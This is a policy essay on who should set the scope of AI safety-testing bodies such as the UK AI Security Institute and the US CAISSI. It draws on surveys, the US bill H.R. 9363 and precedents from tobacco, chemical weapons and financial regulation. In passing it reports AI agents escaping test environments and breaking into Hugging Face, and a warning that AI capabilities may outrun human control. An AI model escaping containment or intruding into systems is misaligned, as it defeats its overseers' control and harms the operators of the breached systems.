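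The record supports Birtwistle's claim about what the government promised. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, had said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Birtwistle also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, pointing to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. In the Dutch case, tax officials used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, and they wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

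Adding bias back to AISI's mandate would not have satisfied two other critics. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, welcomed the prospect of tests on military uses of AI but feared that superficial ones would make unsafe systems look safe. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, thought that AISI was already too concerned with "narrow AI risk" and should have become a centre for helping people adopt AI.

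Kyle replied that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He addressed results by telling people that somebody was working on the problem, but he didn't address the complaint about having a say.

### What people worry about, and whom they trust

Several surveys published in 2025 help test the two claims about the public. For *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. YouGov polled 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on powerful AI. In the United States, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025.

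| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes | Has met this AI harm at least a few times | False information 61%; financial fraud 58%; deepfakes 58% |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes | Important that government or regulators can stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product | 88% |
| YouGov for ControlAI | Supports a law making developers prove that AI is safe before release | 87% |
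| YouGov for ControlAI | Trusts technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation | 9% |
| Pew | Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | Public 66%; experts 70% |
| Pew | Extremely or very concerned about job losses | Public 56%; experts 25% |
| Pew | Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | Public 55%; experts 55% |
| Gallup | Independent experts should carry out safety tests | 72% |

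Kyle's claim is strongest on fraud, which he put in AISI's scope in his letter and which most people in the British survey said they had encountered. It is weaker on bias. More than half of Americans were highly concerned about bias, nearly as many as were concerned about losing jobs to AI, and the experts were just as concerned as the public. British opinion may differ, but these figures give no reason to think the public regards bias as a minor issue.

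The surveys don't prove the Ada Lovelace Institute right either. None of these questions was about AISI, which most people have probably never heard of. Someone can worry about biased software and expect the equality regulator, rather than AISI, to deal with it. The institute was also a party to the dispute, although it did the fieldwork for its survey before Kyle announced the change.

The clearest mismatch is that most people want a public body that can stop a dangerous product, and AISI can't, whatever harms are in its scope. Low trust in technology executives also suggests people would be uneasy about a tester that needs companies' permission to see their models. Gallup's result is better news for evaluation bodies, but only if the public sees a government institute as independent. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, 44% of Americans trusted the US to regulate AI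 effectively and 47% did not.

### What a survey of worries cannot settle

People's answers about AI's risks depend on whether the survey names the risk for them. Pew named bias and then asked how concerned people were, which makes it easy to say "very". In June 2025, Pew asked Americans who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships, a harm that few evaluation bodies do much work on.

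People also worry most about harms they have seen or heard about. Millions have received a scam message, but nobody has lived through a pandemic designed with AI. Governments fund experts partly to look for dangers the public can't yet see, so low public concern is a poor reason to drop a harm from the mandate. The fieldwork for these surveys also predates July 2026, when AI agents escaped from test environments, and loss of control may worry more people now.

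National averages can hide the people at greatest risk. In the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes' survey, 39% of the public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. If ministers set AISI's scope by majority opinion, they would give least weight to the harms that fall mainly on minorities, whom Scharpf thinks a government must protect to be legitimate.

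Above all, asking people how worried they are about a harm doesn't make them decide how to divide a limited staff among harms. Suppose that 55% of people are very concerned about bias and would each give it 10 of AISI's 100 testers, while everyone else would give it none. The average is then 5.5 testers, so even though a majority is very concerned, the public would, on average, assign about 95% of the testers to other work. A scope that gives bias no testers at all would also conflict with these preferences.

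A survey could test Kyle's claim more directly by telling respondents what AISI does, listing the other bodies responsible for each harm, and asking respondents to divide the 100 testers among the harms. But their answers would depend on whether they believed those other bodies do the work, and nobody in Britain yet routinely tests the underlying models for hiring discrimination.

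## Who should set the mandate, and how should it change?

A government can learn from surveys what people worry about, but somebody still has to turn those worries into a list of harms and revise it as AI changes. A minister can do this by announcement, as Kyle did when he renamed AISI. A legislature can write the scope into a statute, or the evaluation body can fill in the details of a definition set by ministers or legislators.

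| Decider | Speed | Stability | Expertise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister, by announcement | Days | Low; a successor can reverse the choice just as fast | Borrowed from advisers | Legislators can question the minister, usually afterwards |
| Legislature, by statute | Years | High | Limited, though hearings help | Elected members debate and vote in public |
| Evaluation body, under a delegated definition | Weeks or months | Medium | Highest | Indirect, through whoever delegated the power |

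When a minister sets the mandate, other politicians can usually only react. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah wrote to the minister for AI on behalf of the Commons science committee. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the government was considering statutory requirements. She could set a deadline for the reply and promise to publish it, but her committee had no power to change what AISI tested.

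A statute lets legislators set the mandate, provided they can agree on what it should say. Two parliamentary committees reported on AI in the autumn of 2026 and stressed different harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrated on equality, privacy and people's ability to get redress. It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates their work. Two months later, the Commons business committee was more concerned with frontier models and escaped agents. An Act of Parliament would have to reconcile these priorities, and the compromise might last for a decade.

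The evaluation body knows most about what a test can measure, and it may be the first to notice a new danger. But its staff will tend to favour harms that are interesting to study or easy to fund, and they have no special authority to decide whose injuries matter most. A virologist can judge how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but not whether ten testers should work on that rather than on software used in hiring.

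Elected politicians should probably choose which kinds of harm the mandate covers, while experts keep the technical details up to date. The main American bill on CAISSI is an attempt at this arrangement.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

H.R. 9363 would give the American centre a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, divides the decisions about the centre's work among several parties:

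- Congress sets the purpose. The centre must measure AI risks, "including national security risks and economic security risks".
- NIST, acting through the centre's director, defines which AI systems are "covered". It has 180 days to publish the definition and may update it whenever the director thinks fit.
- The director decides whether to publish an evaluation.
- Developers decide whether to take part, and whether the public may see the information they supply.
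- Congress decides whether the centre continues, because the whole section lapses after five years.

The bill's stated purpose can be read broadly. The word "including" leaves room for other risks, and the bill does not define "economic security", which could mean the theft of trade secrets or extend to fraud and mass job losses. The director may also evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system", which could justify testing companion chatbots. Other parts of the bill suggest a narrower reading. Its examples for voluntary testing agreements are cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director must consult the departments responsible for energy, defence and homeland security, along with the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. The bill does not name loss of control.

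The bill lets the centre's director define which systems are covered, which determines the harms only indirectly. The definition has to identify the "characteristics and capabilities" of systems that matter to national or economic security, so the mandate is linked to capabilities, and the centre can rewrite the technical part. If models began to show a dangerous new ability, the director could add them to the definition within weeks, after coordinating with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA. Amending a statute would take much longer. But the bill does not require the director to give reasons for a change or invite public comment on it, though it does name developers among the people to consult on the research behind the definition.

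The rules on information are a bigger concession to developers. Suppose a company gives the centre documents showing that its model helped testers break into a hospital's computers. The centre could not publish the documents without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use them to regulate the activity they describe. The bill is less clear about the centre's own findings, because they come from testing a model the company supplied.

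Some protection is reasonable while participation is voluntary, but this is broader than necessary. American law stops people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but lets the Federal Aviation Administration act on what the board finds. A similar rule for AI would make it less risky for companies to be candid while still letting regulators use what the centre learns.

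The bill would make publication optional, which would leave CAISSI roughly where it is now. It would not have prevented the halt in the centre's public reports, since the director could decline to publish and would have no protection against dismissal. The bill would still help by requiring the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months, letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council, and allowing the centre to share information with bodies such as AISI.

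The five-year limit forces Congress to reconsider the mandate, which is useful when nobody knows what AI will be able to do in 2031. But it would be far too slow if it were the only occasion for revising the centre's purpose. If a harm appeared at a random point in the five years, the next review would be two and a half years away on average, and Congress would then need time to legislate. Closing the centre by default is also a poor arrangement for a body that needs to recruit specialists, because opponents could shut it down just by delaying a vote. A compulsory review with automatic continuation would prompt the same debate without that risk.

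### How far the bill has got

The House received the bill on 18 June and the science committee advanced it a week later, according to *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page from the American Institute of Physics' science-policy service. The bill tracker Modern Action gives the vote as 29 to 0 and lists it as the latest action. The committee amended the substitute text before voting, so the version it approved may differ in detail. Congress had still not agreed on any AI bill by late November.

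The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), an earlier bill for a similar centre, passed the same committee unanimously in September 2024 with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but never became law. Its stated purpose was to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The matching sentence in the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) mentions only the evaluation of AI systems. A rival text published by Bill Sponsor keeps safety and adds reliability and security. The harms the centre would be expected to study could therefore depend on which draft passes.

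A simple mandate can also become tied to a larger bargain. Roll Call reported that Obernolte was working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a wider draft framework that would combine a legal basis for the centre with limits on many state AI laws. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill that would authorise $300 million for the centre over three years. It reports that labour groups, civil-society organisations and Democrats attacked the bill's override of state laws, a dispute that has little to do with what the centre should test.

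### The thresholds Britain has not set

Britain has no comparable bill for AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. The first was that nobody had defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The second was the lack of any statutory power to access models.

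The committee thought that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers. The reasoning is sound for questions of acceptability. AISI might estimate that a model raises the yearly chance of some disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but no test can show whether the model's benefits justify the added risk.

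Other fields have written such numbers down. Since 2001, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, has treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Experts chose these figures, but Parliament had already set the general standard in a 1974 Act, which requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Governments could copy this division of labour for AI more easily than the figures, because industrial safety has long records of accidents and there are none for loss of control of AI.

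"Accountable to Parliament" also needs a more specific definition. The phrase fits even what happened in February 2025, when Kyle changed AISI's scope and then told MPs. Accountability would constrain a minister only if MPs heard about a change, and had time to object, before it took effect.

### The letters of November 2026

Governments are expected to answer a Commons committee's report within two months, so a formal reply was not due until January 2027, but the prime minister responded in part much sooner. On 29 November, AISI's directors warned him in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" how far it would go, but believed that capabilities might outrun people's ability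 to oversee and control them. They also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange. Burnham proposed four principles:

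1. People stay in control of AI at every level, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
4. AI serves good purposes, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, added that Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. That evening the government released Burnham's two-page letter to MPs, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

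Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in the committee's report. The two sets overlap on incident reporting and independent checks. But none of the four principles defines an acceptable risk, and "good purposes" could be read to cover every harm or almost none, so the first gap the committee identified remains.

The episode shows how quickly a government can act by announcement. AISI had a new international task within a day of its directors' letter, while American supporters of a statutory centre have been trying to get one for more than two years. Plans announced this way can also fall behind schedule. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubted that the timetable for an international agreement would hold, given Burnham's first four months in office.

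An evaluation body can also shape its own mandate without any formal power to do so. AISI studies loss of control, so its directors could warn the prime minister about it by letter with some authority, and his response gave them more of that work. A body that does not study hiring discrimination is unlikely to write such a letter about it. An initial choice of scope can therefore reinforce itself, even if everyone acts in good faith.

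### Tobacco and the agency that stretched its own mandate

An agency that wants to cover a new harm can try reading its existing mandate more broadly. The FDA tried this with tobacco. American law gave it authority over drugs and devices, including products other than food that are "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". In August 1996 the agency concluded that nicotine met this definition and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It then issued rules to keep tobacco companies from selling and advertising to children.

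The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. The majority reasoned as follows:

1. The law lets the FDA allow a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use.
2. The FDA had itself found that tobacco was extremely dangerous.
3. If the law covered cigarettes, the FDA would therefore have to ban them.
4. Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965, all of which assumed that it would stay on sale, and for decades the FDA had told Congress that it had no authority over the subject.

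The majority concluded that Congress could not have meant to give the agency this power, even though smoking was perhaps the country's greatest threat to public health. The dissenting judges thought the law's plain words and purpose both covered nicotine.

Congress gave the FDA the authority in June 2009, almost 13 years after the agency had claimed it. The FDA estimated that tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. The new statute suited tobacco better than the old one would have, because it replaced the test of safety, which no cigarette could pass, with a test of what protects public health, and barred the FDA from banning cigarettes altogether. It also let the agency extend its authority to other tobacco products by making a rule.

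That power to extend is the part most worth copying. It lets legislators name the core subjects and experts add similar ones through a public procedure. But the process was slow in practice. The FDA did not add e-cigarettes until May 2016, after the share of high-school students using them had risen from 1.5% in 2011 to 16% in 2015. Some manufacturers then switched to synthetic nicotine, which fell outside a definition based on tobacco, and Congress had to amend the law again in 2022. When a definition depends on an ingredient, manufacturers can avoid it by changing the ingredient. The nearest equivalent in AI is a threshold based on training compute, since a developer may find a way to reach the same capability with less. H.R. 9363 avoids this problem by defining systems by what they can do.

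If CAISI stretched its mandate, it would face less legal risk than the FDA did, because a court has little reason to strike down a report that doesn't require anyone to do anything. The obstacles would be political, since developers could refuse access to their models and the White House could stop the work. The more direct lesson from the FDA is that its decades of denying authority over tobacco became evidence against it when it later claimed that authority. An evaluation body that leaves out a subject should therefore say that it does not cover the subject now, without suggesting that it never could.

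### The Chemical Weapons Convention's list and catch-all clause

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons broadly enough to cover poisons that nobody has predicted. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and is held in types and quantities that match that purpose. Specialists call this the "general purpose criterion". Separately, three lists, called schedules, name the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check. The first schedule has the strictest limits and covers agents with few peaceful uses, such as sarin. The third covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

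Chlorine shows why the clause is needed. It is on none of the schedules, because cities worldwide use it to purify water, but dropping it on people is still a chemical attack. When investigators found that this had happened in Syria, nobody had to amend the schedules before calling it a violation.

The lists matter too. In March 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The attack was illegal under the general definition, but Novichoks were not on the schedules, so governments had no routine duty to declare them. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add Novichoks and a group of other nerve agents to the first schedule, the first additions in the treaty's history. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That was quick for a treaty, because member states can revise the schedules through a simplified procedure,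 whereas a single country's vote can block an amendment to the treaty itself.

An evaluation body could use the same design. Its list would name the subjects it tests in every frontier model, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A general clause would let it examine any other AI system that could seriously harm people or their rights, without waiting for a minister to add a subject. The EU's Code of Practice already takes a similar approach, with four fixed risks and a process for finding others, but it places the duty on companies.

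The main weakness is that routine work focuses on what is listed. Inspectors regularly visit plants that handle scheduled chemicals, while an unlisted chemical may get attention only after somebody has used it. Testers busy with cyber evaluations might likewise go years without using the general clause, so a mandate with such a clause should also reserve some staff to apply it.

General words are also easier to dispute. The convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces used a drug-based gas to end a siege in a Moscow theatre, killing more than 120 hostages. Member states did not formally decide until December 2021 that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with the exemption, and ten voted against. An AI clause would be even harder to apply. The chemical clause depends on purpose, but companion chatbots are not designed to make teenagers harm themselves,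 so an AI clause would have to refer to consequences, which are wider and less certain than intentions.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's reports on its own limits

A body that cannot change its scope can at least tell people where that scope ends. The Treasury and Parliament decide which financial activities the FCA regulates. Since June 2019, five months after London Capital & Finance collapsed, the FCA has told people where that boundary lies. In its perimeter reports, which it planned to publish annually, it describes harms it sees at or beyond the boundary and says where it thinks the law should change. A Treasury minister and the FCA's chief executive also meet to discuss the boundary and publish a record of the discussion.

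Each year, AISI could list the harms it noticed but did not test for, and say whether any other body was equipped to deal with them. The first list would probably include hiring discrimination. Listing these harms would leave the decision about the mandate with elected politicians, but make it harder for them to claim they didn't know about the gaps. It would need no new law, cost little and suit AISI well.

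A government can take years to act on a public recommendation, even one it accepts. "Buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers spread a payment over several weeks without interest, were mostly exempt from FCA regulation under an old rule for short, interest-free credit. In February 2021, a review for the FCA reported that use of these loans had nearly quadrupled in a year, to £2.7 billion, and called for urgent regulation. Ministers agreed at once, but the legislation did not pass until July 2025, and the FCA's regulation of the loans was due to begin a year after that. A duty to reply within 90 days, like the American transportation secretary's, would at least have forced ministers to keep explaining the delay.

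A body also tends to see only the gaps near its existing work. The FCA at least got calls from savers about mini-bonds, but AISI has no comparable source of public complaints. Without evidence from regulators, charities and AI incident databases, its report would mostly describe gaps in testing for weapons and cyberattack risks.

H.R. 9363 would require the commerce secretary to report to two congressional committees every year on CAISSI's goals, its staff shortages and any emerging capabilities that could affect national or economic security. That report is the obvious place to list the serious harms that the centre came across and decided not to study, and Congress could add this requirement to the bill. But the list would go through the secretary, whose department sets the centre's priorities, so the committees should also get the director's version.

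### Adding a harm and dropping one

An evaluation body should have a more demanding procedure for dropping a harm from its mandate than for adding one, although there is little difference between the two in these precedents. If it adds a harm that turns out to be unimportant, it wastes some testers' time, but its own results will reveal the mistake. Dropping an important harm is harder to correct, because the body has stopped collecting the evidence and may never discover its mistake.

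A minister or the body's director could add a subject immediately, as might be necessary after an incident like the Hugging Face breach. To remove one, the minister would have to publish the reasons, name another body already testing for the harm, and give a parliamentary committee perhaps three months to take evidence. Under this rule, Kyle could still have taken bias out of AISI's work, but he would first have had to show who was going to test for it.

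One objection is that the list would keep growing until the body had too many subjects to do any of them well. To prevent this, emergency additions could expire after two years unless the body publishes evidence for keeping them. Another objection is that voters may have elected a new government to change priorities. But three months is a short delay for a government with a term of several years, and the government could reorder the work in the meantime, as long as every subject kept some staff.
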